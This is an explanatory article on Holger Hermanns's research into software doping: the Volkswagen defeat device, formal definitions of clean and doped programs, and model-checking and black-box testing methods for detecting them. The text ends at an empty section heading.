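# Holger Hermanns on software doping: defining and detecting software that works against its users

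## Software doping and the diesel emissions scandal

Software doping means hiding functions in a product's software that serve the manufacturer or another party against the interest of the user or society. The best-known case is the diesel emissions scandal. It broke in September 2015, when American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to clean their exhaust properly only during official tests. Smaller examples involve printers, laptops and smartphones.

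Holger Hermanns is a professor of computer science at Saarland University in Germany, where he heads the Dependable Systems and Software group. His field is verification, proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Since 2016, he and colleagues in Germany, Argentina and Spain have worked on defining and detecting software doping.

### The Volkswagen case

Diesel engines emit more nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of pungent, unhealthy gases, than petrol engines do. The European Union limited diesel cars to 180 milligrams per kilometre under its Euro 5 standard and to 80 under Euro 6, but these limits applied on a test bench. As the journalist Schwarzer describes in *Ten years of the diesel scandal*, the engine control unit in Volkswagen's cars, the small computer that runs the engine, recognised the official test and switched to settings that brought NOx down to the permitted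 level. In ordinary driving it switched back, and the cars emitted up to forty times more NOx. This was a defeat device, the term engineers and regulators use for hardware or software that weakens a vehicle's emission controls outside the official test. Volkswagen had installed it in about eleven million cars worldwide.

Cheating was easy because the test never changed. When the scandal broke, every new model in the European Union had to follow the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a speed profile of 1,180 seconds. The test took place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car can drive while standing still. A car's control unit already reads its speed, so it can compare that speed with the known profile. It can also detect that some of the wheels are not turning. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) calls it trivial to write software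 that recognizes a single, precisely defined test and turns off the exhaust cleaning everywhere else. The manufacturers also had a motive, since effective exhaust treatment costs money.

Regulators have since made the test harder for software to recognise. A newer laboratory cycle has replaced the NEDC in many countries, and according to the German science news service idw, every new model in Europe has also had to pass an emissions test on the road since September 2017. Criminal cases over the scandal are still in court. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* reports that the last large fraud trial, against six former Volkswagen managers and employees, opened on 24 November 2026 with dates set until December 2028, and that an appeal against the 2025 convictions of four others is still pending.

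### What counts as doping

In *Facets of Software Doping*, Hermanns and three co-authors (Barthe, D'Argenio et al., 2018) tried to identify what the Volkswagen software has in common with less notorious products. The paper had first appeared at a conference on Corfu in October 2016, about a year after the scandal broke. Under their working definition, a software system is doped if the manufacturer has hidden a function in it that "intentionally favors a designated party" at the expense of the licensee or society. They write "licensee" because the buyer of a device usually owns the hardware but only holds a licence for its software.

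The simplest case, and in the authors' view probably the most common, is a printer that refuses a third-party ink cartridge although the cartridge is technically compatible. The refusal helps the manufacturer sell its own ink and leaves the customer with a cheaper cartridge that is useless. The customer can see that the printer has stopped, but can't see the code or, usually, the reason for the refusal. Printers that warn of low toner earlier than necessary are a clearer case of concealment, because their owners see what looks like a measurement and replace a cartridge that still has toner in it.

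Some smartphones have come closer to the Volkswagen pattern. Barthe and colleagues cite reports that Samsung's Galaxy S4 ran its processor at a higher clock speed when its software detected a benchmark, a standard program for comparing the speed of devices. Owners would not notice this in daily use. The manufacturer again benefits, because the phone looks faster in reviews than it is in normal use. The harm is milder than with the cars because it falls on buyers who relied on the score rather than on everyone near a road.

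Chip-tuning, in which a vehicle's owner has its control units reprogrammed to change its power, fuel consumption or emissions, illustrates why the definition mentions society and the licensee separately. The owner wants the change, but society may not, for instance when the new software overrides the legal speed limit built into a scooter or an electric bike. Barthe and colleagues call this a remarkable variation of software doping. Read strictly, though, their definition does not cover it. The definition requires that the manufacturer put the functionality in, but in chip-tuning the owner arranges it, quite possibly against the manufacturer's wishes. The functionality is also hidden only from the authorities and other road users, not from the owner.

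The diesel cars meet every condition for software doping. The function was hidden and deliberate, and it served the interests of the manufacturer, not those of the public or the customers, who had bought a supposedly clean car.

### The problem of intention

The authors had the most trouble with the condition of intention, and they show why with an episode from February 2016. A glitch in an update to Apple's operating system made some iPhone 6 handsets stop working and display "Error 53". The affected phones had been to repair shops that Apple had not authorised, so to many owners this looked like a punishment for going elsewhere. Had it been deliberate, it would have been a clear case of doping, with a hidden function driving customers to the manufacturer's own repair service. Apple apologised and released a new version that restored the phones.

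Barthe and colleagues point out that if Apple's designers had meant to mistreat these customers, the same behaviour could have qualified as doping. An examiner with the phone, or even the complete code, would have found the same thing either way, because neither a test nor a proof can establish what the designers intended. Barthe and colleagues therefore decided to study doping without taking intention into account. In *Is your software on dope?*, where the same group formalised the idea mathematically, D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) take a slightly softer position, keeping the possibility of intention in mind but not trying to capture it precisely. Intention has remained part of the informal definition. *Software doping* (Biewer, 2023), a dissertation from Hermanns's group, still describes the hidden functionality as "intentionally included by the manufacturer" and gives the formal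 definitions alongside.

In the technical sense, "doped" means only that a program fails a stated definition of clean behaviour, so the label can apply to a phone disabled by a careless update as well as to a car with a defeat device. Readers who see the word in a test result may take it as an accusation, but showing fraud requires other evidence. In the trial that opened in Braunschweig in November 2026, the defendants are accused of knowing about the illegal device and failing to stop the production and sale of the cars. Exhaust measurements can help show that the device existed, but not who knew about it.

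Judging software by its behaviour rather than its manufacturer's intent seems reasonable, as long as nobody treats a failed test as proof of guilt. Outsiders can observe behaviour, whereas a manufacturer can always claim that it was an accident. The owner of a dead phone or someone living beside a busy road suffers the same damage whether or not it was deliberate.

The formal definitions compare a program's outputs under different conditions and do not include intention, secrecy or anybody's interests. The group leaves judgements about secrecy and interests to what it calls the contract, an agreement on which inputs count as standard and how much deviation is tolerable. Whoever writes the contract decides, in effect, what society or the user is entitled to expect.

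### Bugs and backdoors

In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019) argue that doping is more than an unusually suspicious kind of bug because it involves a "disagreement of intentions". When a program has a bug, the manufacturer and the user agree that it misbehaves. But when a manufacturer makes a printer reject third-party cartridges, the manufacturer believes the printer is working correctly, while the customer believes it is broken. The paper identifies the same disagreement in data privacy, where companies and data protection agencies hold notoriously different views of how software should handle personal data.

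This again depends on intention, which raises the same difficulty as the iPhone case. Apple's apology and repair are what one would expect after a bug, but a company caught doping has every reason to react in the same way. The other two proposed differences are easier to check. A bug is most often a small coding error, while doping can run through a considerable part of a program, although the group's toy examples, a doped printer and a doped emission control, each differ from the undoped version by little more than one added condition. A manufacturer can also find its own bugs before the product leaves the factory, but nobody can expect it to search for functions it put there on purpose, so that search falls to the people who deal with the finished product.

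The last difference matters most for the later work of Hermanns and his colleagues. Ordinarily the manufacturer tests and verifies the software, with access to the source code and the specification. An outsider who suspects doping normally has neither, because the software is proprietary, and so must rely on black-box testing, which uses only the product's inputs and outputs.

Doping also differs from a backdoor, a concealed way into a system for someone who knows that it exists. D'Argenio and colleagues mention a prominent example, a cryptographic random number generator that the American standards agency NIST had standardised. Security researchers had already studied this sort of sabotage by insiders, but the group holds that software doping "goes far beyond inclusion of backdoors". Hermanns gave the reason in an interview, *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns* (Hermanns and Steffen, 2025).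 In the diesel case, the manufacturer itself had built in the harmful elements, and they took effect whenever somebody drove the car. There was no separate attacker and no loophole for one to use. Hermanns conceded that this seems "technically a bit lame" as an attack, but it was extremely difficult to detect, and he attributes thousands of premature deaths in Europe to it.

### Owning the car but not its software

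Hermanns wrote about the matter for a wider public in a short opinion piece. The Saarland Informatics Campus, the home of computer science at his university, published it on 9 March 2018, when German cities faced possible driving bans for older diesel cars. Hamburg imposed the first ban two months later, according to *Dieselgate*, Clean Energy Wire's timeline of the scandal.

In *Digital disempowerment on and off the road*, Hermanns writes that experts agree that a diesel can run more cleanly than a petrol engine if the car has the right exhaust-treatment components and software that coordinates them properly. He therefore does not argue against diesel engines, and the question is whether the software coordinates the components as it could. In 2014, before the scandal, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, drove fifteen diesel vehicles fitted with portable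 measuring equipment. Schwarzer reports that they exceeded the NOx limits sevenfold on average and that the worst was more than 24 times over, but some of the cars met every limit on the road, which supports Hermanns on the engineering.

Hermanns adds that drivers have no power over any of this, because they own the car but not its software and have neither the means nor the right to look inside it. The only exception he names is the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's federal motor transport authority, and he complains that it makes little use of its privilege. The KBA carries out test drives and then discusses the results with the manufacturer, in Audi's case over several weeks. A test drive can reveal an error or even a criminal offence, but it can never show that everything is right, because it covers only the situations that occurred during the drive. The group later backed this point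 with a formal argument. The same objection applies to the road tests introduced half a year before he wrote, which are harder to recognise than a laboratory cycle but still sample only a small part of what a car may do.

He therefore asks why the KBA does not analyse the software in detail. Ideally, he writes, no software would enter a car without a guarantee that it will always do the right thing, but he admits that nobody can currently give such a guarantee and that the problem is scientifically unsolved. An inspector who reads the code could still find a suspicious switch that a test drive would miss, even without being able to certify the rest of the software. A more practical obstacle is expertise. In the later interview, Hermanns said that the KBA's experts can measure exhaust emissions but do not know much about software analysis and verification.

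The piece also mentions BMW, which by its own account had accidentally installed the wrong software in part of its diesel fleet. Hermanns compares this with the far more sophisticated programs that could detect at any moment whether polluting was in the manufacturer's interest. The effect on the driver is much the same in both cases, a view also reflected in the formal work.

Hermanns's sharpest criticism is of CO2MPAS, a program the European Commission uses to estimate a new car model's carbon dioxide emissions, which then determine the vehicle tax. Its code, about 5,000 lines of Python, is open to everyone, which Hermanns counts in its favour. But the program considers only the car's hardware and ignores the software that will run on it. CO2MPAS had no part in the diesel fraud, which concerned NOx. Hermanns objects that the Commission had adopted such a method after a scandal in which the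 same engine ran clean or dirty depending on its software.

Hermanns ends by extending the argument to smartphones and printers, saying that software that at best only its manufacturer can understand disenfranchises the customer. In the interview he went further and called for a right to inspect any software that influences people or the things they own. His example was an electric bike charger that could start to charge less well after the two-year warranty ran out, without the owner ever learning why. Barbara Steffen, the interviewer, objected that people who know what the software does might create a new safety risk. Hermanns granted that users might then want to change it, and that a badly reconfigured charger could overheat a battery and start a fire. He proposed letting users submit their modified code to a verification tool, which would prove that the code respects the safety limits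 before it runs. He said the technical questions behind such a tool are "still wide open".

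## Formal definitions of clean and doped programs

In *Is your software on dope?*, D'Argenio and colleagues treat a program as a function that someone sets up and then gives inputs. For a printer, the set-up is the cartridge, the input is a document, and the output is either printed pages or a warning light. They ignore how the program arrives at its output. They reached their definitions of a clean program in steps, because each simple version misclassified some example.

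### Identical outputs for standard inputs

The obvious starting point is that a printer should treat all compatible cartridges alike. Let S(p)(i) stand for the set of outputs that program S can produce with cartridge p and document i. The program is then clean if, for any two compatible cartridges p and p′ and any document i,

S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i)

This definition correctly excludes a printer that prints only with the manufacturer's own cartridges and turns on the warning light for any other brand.

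A decent printer can also violate the equation. Suppose the manufacturer develops a new file format that prints more efficiently but needs extra technology in the cartridge. The printer still prints every ordinary document with every compatible cartridge, but it prints the new format only with cartridges that support it. No customer is worse off, yet two compatible cartridges now give different results for the same new-format document. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore require equal outputs only for standard inputs, the inputs for which correct behaviour is agreed. The equation has to hold only when i belongs to the set StdIn. This is their first official definition of a clean program.

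In his dissertation, Biewer calls the 2017 definition strict cleanness and makes it more flexible. The 2017 version compares each cartridge in a single compatible set with all the others, which makes little sense if some are black and some are colour. Biewer replaces the set with a list of pairs to compare, so that black cartridges are compared only with other black ones. The list can also pair every version of a program with one reference version. D'Argenio and colleagues had considered comparing a program with its specification, but point out that the manufacturer writes the specification too, and an outsider may never see it.

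### Robust cleanness

The Volkswagen software counts as clean under this definition. The standard inputs for a diesel car are those of the official test, on which the software behaved properly. An emission control also has no cartridge to exchange, so the equation only compares the program with itself.

Regulators run the test to learn something about driving in general, however. If somebody drives almost as the test prescribes, the car should emit almost what it emitted on the test. To make "almost" precise, D'Argenio and colleagues introduce a distance between inputs, dIn, and a distance between outputs, dOut. Any measure will do if it gives zero between a thing and itself and the same value in both directions. They add two fixed numbers, the input tolerance κi and the output tolerance κo. For a program that has no cartridges and gives exactly one output per input, robust cleanness then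 means that for every standard input i and every input i′,

if dIn(i, i′) ≤ κi, then dOut(S(i), S(i′)) ≤ κo

The second input, i′, only has to be close enough to a standard input and need not be standard itself. Biewer gives the example of a car that emits 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the NEDC and 240 when driven through the same cycle 5 km/h slower throughout. He would count this as a violation because the input has hardly changed but the output has tripled.

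The input tolerance has an upper limit because a definition that covered every conceivable input would classify a product as doped even when it favours its own brand for safety. Barthe and colleagues describe a smart battery that stops charging when another brand's charger delivers an unusually high current. The battery may accept the same current from a charger of its own brand, because the two devices share a protocol that makes fast charging safe.

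Robust cleanness compares a car with its own performance on the test, so it does not guarantee low emissions. A car that is equally dirty everywhere is robustly clean, and a legal limit is needed to exclude it. The faulty BMW software was apparently of this kind. Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues (2018), in *Verification, Testing, and Runtime Monitoring of Automotive Exhaust Emissions*, write that it raised emissions both on the road and on the chassis dynamometer. Oddly, a car that runs much cleaner off the test than on it also counts as doped, because the output distance is symmetric.

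### Programs with several possible outputs

Many programs can respond to the same input in more than one way, at least as far as an observer can tell. Exhaust chemistry, for instance, varies a little from run to run. The definition then has to compare two sets of outputs, and D'Argenio and colleagues require a match in both directions:

1. for every output o in S(i) there is an output o′ in S(i′) with dOut(o, o′) ≤ κo
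2. for every output o′ in S(i′) there is an output o in S(i) with dOut(o, o′) ≤ κo

Suppose a car always emits 1 unit on the test, but sometimes emits 1 and sometimes 10 when conditions differ slightly from the test. Condition 1 holds because the 1 emitted on the test can also occur off it, but condition 2 fails because nothing on the test corresponds to the 10. Biewer calls condition 2 u-robust cleanness, for "upper", because it stops a program from adding new behaviour near the standard inputs. Condition 1 is l-robust cleanness, for "lower", because it stops a program from losing behaviour it has on the standard inputs. The two conditions coincide for programs with only one possible output for each input.

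The 2017 paper packs both conditions into a single number, the Hausdorff distance between two sets A and B:

H(A, B) = max { sup over a in A of inf over b in B of dOut(a, b), sup over b in B of inf over a in A of dOut(a, b) }

For each output in either set, one measures how close the other set comes to it, and the Hausdorff distance H is the largest of these gaps. The paper treats H ≤ κo as equivalent to the two conditions. Biewer later found that this is not quite true. The two conditions always imply H ≤ κo, but the reverse fails in some corner cases. This can happen when infinitely many outputs come ever closer to meeting the tolerance and none of them does.

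### A toy engine

D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a very small model of an emission control system. Its input is the throttle position x, which is above 0 and at most 2. The program chooses a dose of urea solution to inject into the exhaust, and the engine then emits x³ / (2 × dose) units of NOx. The ordinary program injects a dose of x², so the emission is x/2. The manipulated program does the same up to throttle 1, the range the official test covers. Above that it injects only x, which saves urea solution but raises the emission to x²/2.

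The contract defines throttle positions up to 1 as standard and measures distance as the absolute difference between two numbers. It sets κi = 2 and κo = 1. No two throttle positions are more than 2 apart, so the contract covers every position. At throttle 1 both engines emit 0.5. At throttle 2 the ordinary engine emits 1, a difference of 0.5, which is within the tolerance of 1. The manipulated engine emits 2, a difference of 1.5, and one such pair is enough to make it doped. The ordinary engine is clean only if all pairs are within the tolerance. They are, because its emissions always differ by half the difference in throttle, so by less than 1.

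### f-cleanness

Two fixed tolerances are rather crude because they allow the same output deviation for an input right next to a standard one as for an input at the edge of the input tolerance. At throttle 1.5 the manipulated engine emits 1.125, which is 0.625 more than at throttle 1. The ordinary engine's emission rises by only 0.25 between the same two positions. Yet this pair of positions does not show that the manipulated engine is doped, because 0.625 is less than κo.

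The third definition therefore makes the permitted output difference a function f of the input difference. A program with one output per input is f-clean if, for every standard input i and every input i′,

dOut(S(i), S(i′)) ≤ f(dIn(i, i′))

Programs with several possible outputs again need a match in both directions. With f(d) = d/2, emissions at throttle positions 0.5 apart may differ by at most 0.25. The ordinary engine's emissions differ by exactly 0.25, while the manipulated engine's differ by 0.625 and so violate the contract. The comparison would detect the manipulation even at throttle 1.01, where the manipulated engine's emissions have risen by about 0.010 and the contract permits 0.005.

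The function may also take the value infinity, in which case the contract sets no requirement for inputs that far apart. Robust cleanness is the special case in which f equals κo up to a distance of κi and infinity beyond it. Later papers by the group use the term "func-clean" for the same idea.

The extra precision requires knowing a suitable f. In the toy example, d/2 fits exactly because the ordinary engine emits x/2, but it leaves no slack, so an engine that used slightly more fuel would fail even without manipulation. Nobody has such a simple formula for a real engine, and a realistic f would have to allow more slack.

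### The same engines under other contracts

The verdict on the manipulated engine depends heavily on the numbers in the contract, as a few variations show.

| Contract | Ordinary engine | Manipulated engine |
|---|---|---|
| κi = 2, κo = 1 | clean | doped |
| κi = 2, κo = 2 | clean | clean |
| κi = 0.7, κo = 1 | clean | clean |
| κi = 2, κo = 0.9 | doped | doped |
| f(d) = d/2 | clean | doped |
| f(d) = 3d/2 | clean | clean |

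The manipulated engine passes when the output tolerance κo is 2, because its emissions range from just above 0 to 2, so no two differ by more than that. The tolerance can also be too strict. At κo = 0.9 the ordinary engine fails too, because it emits 0.05 at throttle 0.1 and 1 at throttle 2, a difference of 0.95. With κi = 2, only output tolerances from 1 up to just under 2 separate the two engines.

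A narrow input tolerance has the same effect as a wide output tolerance. With κo = 1, the manipulated engine fails only if x′²/2 exceeds x/2 by more than 1, where x is a standard throttle position and x′ is a position above 1. Starting from x = 1, x′ must exceed √3, or about 1.73, which is about 0.73 away. The distance is greater from any lower standard position. If κi is below about 0.73, the positions that would fail are too far away to be compared, and the manipulated engine is robustly clean.

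For f-cleanness, the manipulated engine's worst case is throttle 1 against throttle 2, where inputs that differ by 1 give outputs that differ by 1.5. Raising the slope of f from 0.5 to 1.5 is just enough to make the engine clean.

### Programs that run continuously

The toy engine reads one throttle position and stops, but a real control unit runs for the whole journey, and the right dose depends on what has happened so far. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore extend the definitions to traces, which record a run as a sequence of inputs and outputs.

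Measuring one overall distance between two complete input sequences does not work. Suppose two drives are identical for ten minutes, during which the car emits far more on one than on the other, and in the eleventh minute the speeds diverge widely. The overall input distance would then exceed κi, and the definition would excuse the early emissions, although nothing in the driving accounted for them. The authors avoid this by looking at the beginnings of the sequences. Write i[..k] for the first k inputs. For a standard sequence i, any sequence i′ and every moment k:

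if dIn(i[..j], i′[..j]) ≤ κi for every j ≤ k, then the outputs up to moment k must match within κo

As before, the match has to work in both directions. A later divergence no longer excuses an earlier difference, and a program that has broken the rule cannot become clean again.

However, the obligation ends once the inputs go beyond κi, and it does not resume if they come back within it. The definition allows this so that a clean program can shut down when an unusual input could harm the system. This makes testing harder, because if the driver leaves the permitted range for a single second, the car's emissions during the rest of the drive do not affect the verdict.

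f-cleanness has no such permanent release. At each moment the permitted difference depends on how far apart the inputs are, and if the distance considers only the current input, the obligation returns as soon as the driver does. To recover robust cleanness as a special case here, D'Argenio and colleagues have to construct a distance that takes account of any earlier straying.

They also make the toy engine more realistic by letting its emissions vary by 10 per cent either way, and they raise κo to 1.1 to allow for this. The manipulated engine still fails because it emits at least 1.8 units at throttle 2 and at most 0.55 at throttle 1, a gap of at least 1.25.

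Later work removes two further simplifications. The 2017 definitions assume that a program produces exactly one output for every input, but a printer that ignores a document produces none. In their 2019 paper on doping tests, Biewer and colleagues treat silence as an output infinitely far from any real output. The 2017 definitions also compare two runs moment by moment, so a driver who brakes correctly but two seconds late can seem far off the profile. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) extends cleanness to allow for deviations in time as well as in value.

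### Standard, committed and anomalous inputs

Towards the end of the 2017 paper, D'Argenio and colleagues combine their definitions into one that divides all inputs into three groups. For standard inputs, such as the official test, the program must behave exactly as regulated, with the same outputs for every compatible set-up. Committed inputs, such as reasonable driving on the road, lie close to the standard ones. No regulation strictly covers them, but the manufacturer commits itself to keeping the outputs within bounds given by f.

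All remaining inputs are anomalous, and for these the definition requires only that the output be uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that inputs less than δ apart give outputs less than ε apart. The program may behave very differently on inputs far from the test, but its output must not jump suddenly between nearby inputs.

This requirement is weak enough that the manipulated toy engine passes it. Both of its program's formulas give 0.5 at throttle 1, so emissions rise faster above that point but never jump. If the contract declares every throttle position above 1 anomalous, the manipulated engine counts as clean. Biewer and colleagues criticise the legal ban on defeat devices on similar grounds, calling it a bit short-sighted because software can worsen emissions drastically by changing its behaviour gradually. D'Argenio and colleagues mention a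 stronger alternative, Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the output may change. A limit of 1 unit of NOx per unit of throttle would separate the two engines, but the contract would have to specify that limit as an additional parameter.

Hermanns and his coauthors give climbing a steep mountain and speeding up on a highway as examples of anomalous driving. Many people do one or the other every day, so a contract based on these examples would leave much ordinary driving under the weakest of its rules.

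### Who sets the contract

A contract for robust cleanness consists of the standard inputs, the two distances and the two tolerances. For f-cleanness, f replaces the tolerances, and for products like printers the contract also lists the compatible set-ups. The definitions work with any values, so a manufacturer that could write its own contract could make its software count as clean without changing it. A printer maker could declare only its own cartridges compatible, and a printer that rejects all others would then be clean. A car maker could choose a wide output tolerance or a narrow input tolerance, or class most driving as anomalous.

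Hermanns and colleagues write that the manufacturer and the user must agree on the contract between them, and that emissions regulations could set parts of it in future. The first point is not very reassuring, since someone buying a printer or a car can hardly negotiate. Biewer and colleagues offer two more practical suggestions. Manufacturers could publish or even advertise the tolerances for each car model, so that customers could compare how robustly clean the models are. Alternatively, the authorities could set the tolerances and distances by law.

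Publication would at least make a lenient contract visible. It probably would not produce strict contracts for NOx, because the harm falls mostly on people other than the buyer. Legally fixed values seem better for cars, where the state already prescribes the test and the limits. Printers and phones have no comparable test, so it remains open who decides the values for them. The group had to choose the tolerances itself when it later tested a Nissan.

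Biewer and colleagues also expect a car with an active defeat device to violate the contract even if the output tolerance is relatively large. A violation is then stronger evidence of doping, because the manufacturer can't blame it on an overly strict limit. A large tolerance works well for detecting blatant manipulation, but it misses programs that stay just within it, so a pass is only weak evidence that a program is clean.

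A generous output tolerance is also useless if the input tolerance is too narrow to reach the point where the software changes its behaviour. The official test already allows the driver a small error in following the speed profile, and Biewer and colleagues suggest an input tolerance slightly larger than that. For Volkswagen's software, the tolerance would not have needed to be very large. Hermanns and colleagues report that in a VW Sharan built in 2013, driving the NEDC 5 km/h slower takes the software out of its test mode in less than three minutes.

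Contracts can also be too strict for any program to satisfy. Suppose a contract includes two official driving cycles, on which a car emits 50 and 200 milligrams per kilometre, and sets the output tolerance at 50. A third drive may lie within the input tolerance of both cycles. On that drive, the car would have to emit at most 100 milligrams to stay close to the first result and at least 150 to stay close to the second, which no software could achieve. Biewer and colleagues call such contracts unsatisfiable and exclude them from their tests.

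## Checking a program against the definitions, with and without its code

An inspector who has a program's code, or a faithful model of it, can try to prove that the program is clean, meaning that it satisfies the contract. Anyone else can only test the finished product. The form of the definitions creates the same difficulty for both.

### Why one run is not enough

Most requirements on software concern one run at a time. If a car must never emit more than 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, a single drive above 80 breaks the rule. Cleanness can only be judged by comparing several runs, or traces, which makes it what computer scientists call a hyperproperty. A drive at 150 milligrams is unremarkable if the car emitted 140 on the official test, but suspicious if it emitted 40.

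A program with one output per input can be checked by comparing two traces at a time, and one bad pair shows that it is doped. If a program can produce several outputs for the same input, the definition requires every run to have a matching run. A bad pair then proves little, because the program might produce a match in another run. To show a violation, one has to rule out every possible match.

*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Biewer and colleagues, gives an example of a requirement that testing can neither confirm nor refute. For every number a system receives, one of its possible outputs must be that same number. A tester cannot confirm this because there are infinitely many numbers to try. If the tester sends 7 a thousand times and never gets 7 back, the requirement is still not refuted, because the system may return 7 the next time. Biewer and colleagues knew of no earlier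 work that generated tests automatically for any hyperproperty.

### Running two copies of the code

When the code is available, the simplest case is a program that runs once and gives one output per input. Each input has only one run, so the "there exists" in the definitions is easy to handle. D'Argenio and colleagues check such programs by self-composition, a technique that two of them had already used to prove that software does not leak secrets. They copy the program, rename the copy's variables so the two cannot interfere, and place the copy after the original. One run of the combined program then contains a run of each, so ordinary verification methods can compare the two outputs at the end.

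The proof for the ordinary toy engine takes only a few lines. It starts from the condition that should hold at the end, |NOx − NOx′| ≤ Y, where Y is the output difference that the contract permits for the two throttle positions x and x′. It then works backwards through the code, replacing each variable with the expression that the program assigns to it. NOx becomes x³ / (2 × dose), the dose becomes x², and the whole expression simplifies to x/2. The same steps turn NOx′ into x′/2. This leaves a condition on the inputs alone:

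|x/2 − x′/2| ≤ Y

Under f(d) = d/2, Y is |x − x′|/2, so the condition always holds and the engine is f-clean. In the manipulated engine, the dose depends on whether the throttle is above 1, so there are four combinations for the two copies. When x is at most 1 and x′ is above it, the condition becomes |x − x′²|/2 ≤ Y. This is false at x = 1 and x′ = 1.5, the pair of positions compared earlier, so the proof fails.

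Unlike a series of tests, the calculation covers every throttle position at once. It must also show that both copies finish, since a program that hangs on only one of two similar inputs is not clean. D'Argenio and colleagues write that the method extends to programs with loops, but they give no example. The method does not suit a real emission control unit, which never terminates and so has no final outputs to compare.

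### Model checking with HyperLTL

For programs that run continuously, the group used MCHyper, a model checker, which is a tool that checks whether a finite model of a system satisfies a logical formula. Engineers often write such formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses operators such as "always" and "until" to describe how a single run, or trace, unfolds over time. HyperLTL adds "for every trace" and "there exists a trace", so one formula can relate several runs. Finkbeiner had helped to develop both HyperLTL and MCHyper.

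Slightly simplified, half of robust cleanness looks like this for the toy engine:

∀π1 ∀π2 ∃π2′: StdIn(π1) → ( G(in(π2) = in(π2′)) ∧ ( dOut(π1, π2′) ≤ κo W dIn(π1, π2′) > κi ) )

Here π1 is a run with standard inputs. The run π2 only supplies another sequence of inputs, and π2′ is a run with those same inputs whose outputs should match those of π1. G means "always". W, the "weak until", requires the outputs to stay within κo until the inputs differ by more than κi, or forever if they never do. After that, as in the definition, the outputs are unconstrained even if the inputs become close again. A mirror-image formula covers the other half.

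MCHyper could not check these formulas, because at the time it accepted only formulas whose quantifiers were all "for every" or all "there exists". The authors therefore rewrote them by hand. For the ordinary engine, they replaced π2′ with π2, which requires every run with the given inputs to match, while the definition requires only one to match. Any program that satisfies this stronger formula also satisfies the original. The replacement worked because the ordinary engine's emissions always lie between 0 and 1.1, so no two runs can differ by more than the tolerance of 1.1. It would not work for every clean program. If a program's output varied at random between 0 and 2 whatever the input, every output would have an exact match among the runs on any other input, but some pairs of outputs would still differ by 2, which exceeds the tolerance.

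The manipulated engine is doped if some run has no match. The proof fixed the throttle at 2 in one run and at either 0.1 or 1 in the other. MCHyper confirmed that all runs at these settings were too far apart and, in a separate check, that such runs exist. Together, these results prove that the engine is doped, but the proof required knowing which throttle positions to try.

The models divided the throttle into steps of 0.1 and the NOx emissions into coarser or finer steps. On a MacBook Air with 4 GB of memory, the checks for robust cleanness took the following times:

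| Engine | NOx step | Transitions in the model | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 1,436 | 0.92 seconds |
| Ordinary | 0.00625 | 60,648 | 22 seconds |
| Manipulated | 0.05 | 3,756 | about 1.6 seconds |
| Manipulated | 0.00625 | 175,944 | 93 to 102 seconds |

The checks for f-cleanness took about as long. These times are short, but the engine has one input and one output, whereas a real control unit also reads temperatures, engine speed and much else. Making the NOx steps eight times finer also increased the number of transitions more than fortyfold. D'Argenio and colleagues concede that the complexity of the technique "imposes some serious limits on its applicability" and call for methods that can handle larger models or analyse program code directly. They had also not yet explored how to verify the continuity requirement for anomalous inputs.

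*Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) removed the need to rewrite formulas by hand by extending MCHyper to formulas that mix "for every" and "there exists". It uses robust cleanness as an example. The check is treated as a game in which one player chooses the runs after "for every" and the other tries to construct the run that should exist. If the second player has a winning strategy, the formula holds. An outsider still cannot use the tool without a model of the software.

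### A reference model for black-box tests

When the code is unavailable, Biewer and colleagues start from conformance testing, in which a tester compares a product with a specification of the outputs it may give at each point. The product fails as soon as it gives an output outside the specification. An outsider has no such specification, so the researchers build one from the contract and a recording of the product's behaviour on the standard inputs. For a car, the recording consists of the speeds driven during the official test and the NOx measured.

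The construction determines what may follow each possible history of inputs and outputs. As long as the inputs have stayed within κi of a standard sequence, the next output must lie within κo of an output recorded at the same point for that sequence. If the inputs have stayed close to several standard sequences, the output must meet this condition for each. Once the inputs have deviated by more than κi from every standard sequence, any output is allowed. These permitted continuations form the reference model. Biewer and colleagues prove that the model is robustly clean and that it contains every run of every robustly clean system under the same contract. A product that does anything outside the model is therefore doped.

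This works only if the contract can be satisfied. Contradictory emission values can prevent that, and so can silence. Suppose a device responds to one standard input and stays silent on another, and a third input lies exactly κi from both. Whether the device responds to the third input or stays silent, it breaks the contract, however large κo is, because silence counts as infinitely far from any response. The recorded behaviour must also be robustly clean, since two similar standard sequences may already have produced very different outputs. A contract with only one recorded run avoids these conflicts, because a product can always satisfy it by repeating the recorded output.

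### The test algorithm

The algorithm keeps a history of the inputs and outputs so far, which is empty at the start. In each round it does one of three things:

1. It stops and reports a pass.
2. It chooses an input, sends it to the product, adds it to the history and starts the next round.
3. It reads an output and checks whether the reference model permits that output after this history. If so, it adds the output to the history and continues. If not, it stops and reports a fail.

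The test algorithm may send a new input only when no output is pending. If it waits for an output and none arrives within a set time, it records silence and checks that like any other output.

Suppose the only recorded run of the toy engine is throttle 1 with an emission of 0.5, and the contract sets κi = 2 and κo = 1. The algorithm sends throttle 2, which is within the input tolerance, so the model permits emissions up to 1.5. The ordinary engine emits 1 and its test can continue, while the manipulated engine emits 2 and fails. Had the algorithm sent throttle 1.5 and then stopped, the manipulated engine would have emitted 1.125 and passed.

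A computer cannot run the algorithm in this form, because the check in step 3 refers to infinitely long standard runs. The practical version sets a maximum length b and limits inputs and outputs to a bounded range of discrete values. The check uses only the first b entries of each standard run, and the test ends with a pass when the history reaches that length. The model of the standard behaviour is finite, so only finitely many comparisons remain and a computer can carry them out. For a test based on the NEDC, b is 1,181, with one speed for each of the 1,180 seconds and one NOx figure at the end.

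The algorithm can test a product without controlling it directly. For a car, the tool can generate a speed profile for a person or robot to drive, then check the recording. The verdict depends on the speeds actually driven, which may differ from the planned ones.

### What a pass and a fail prove

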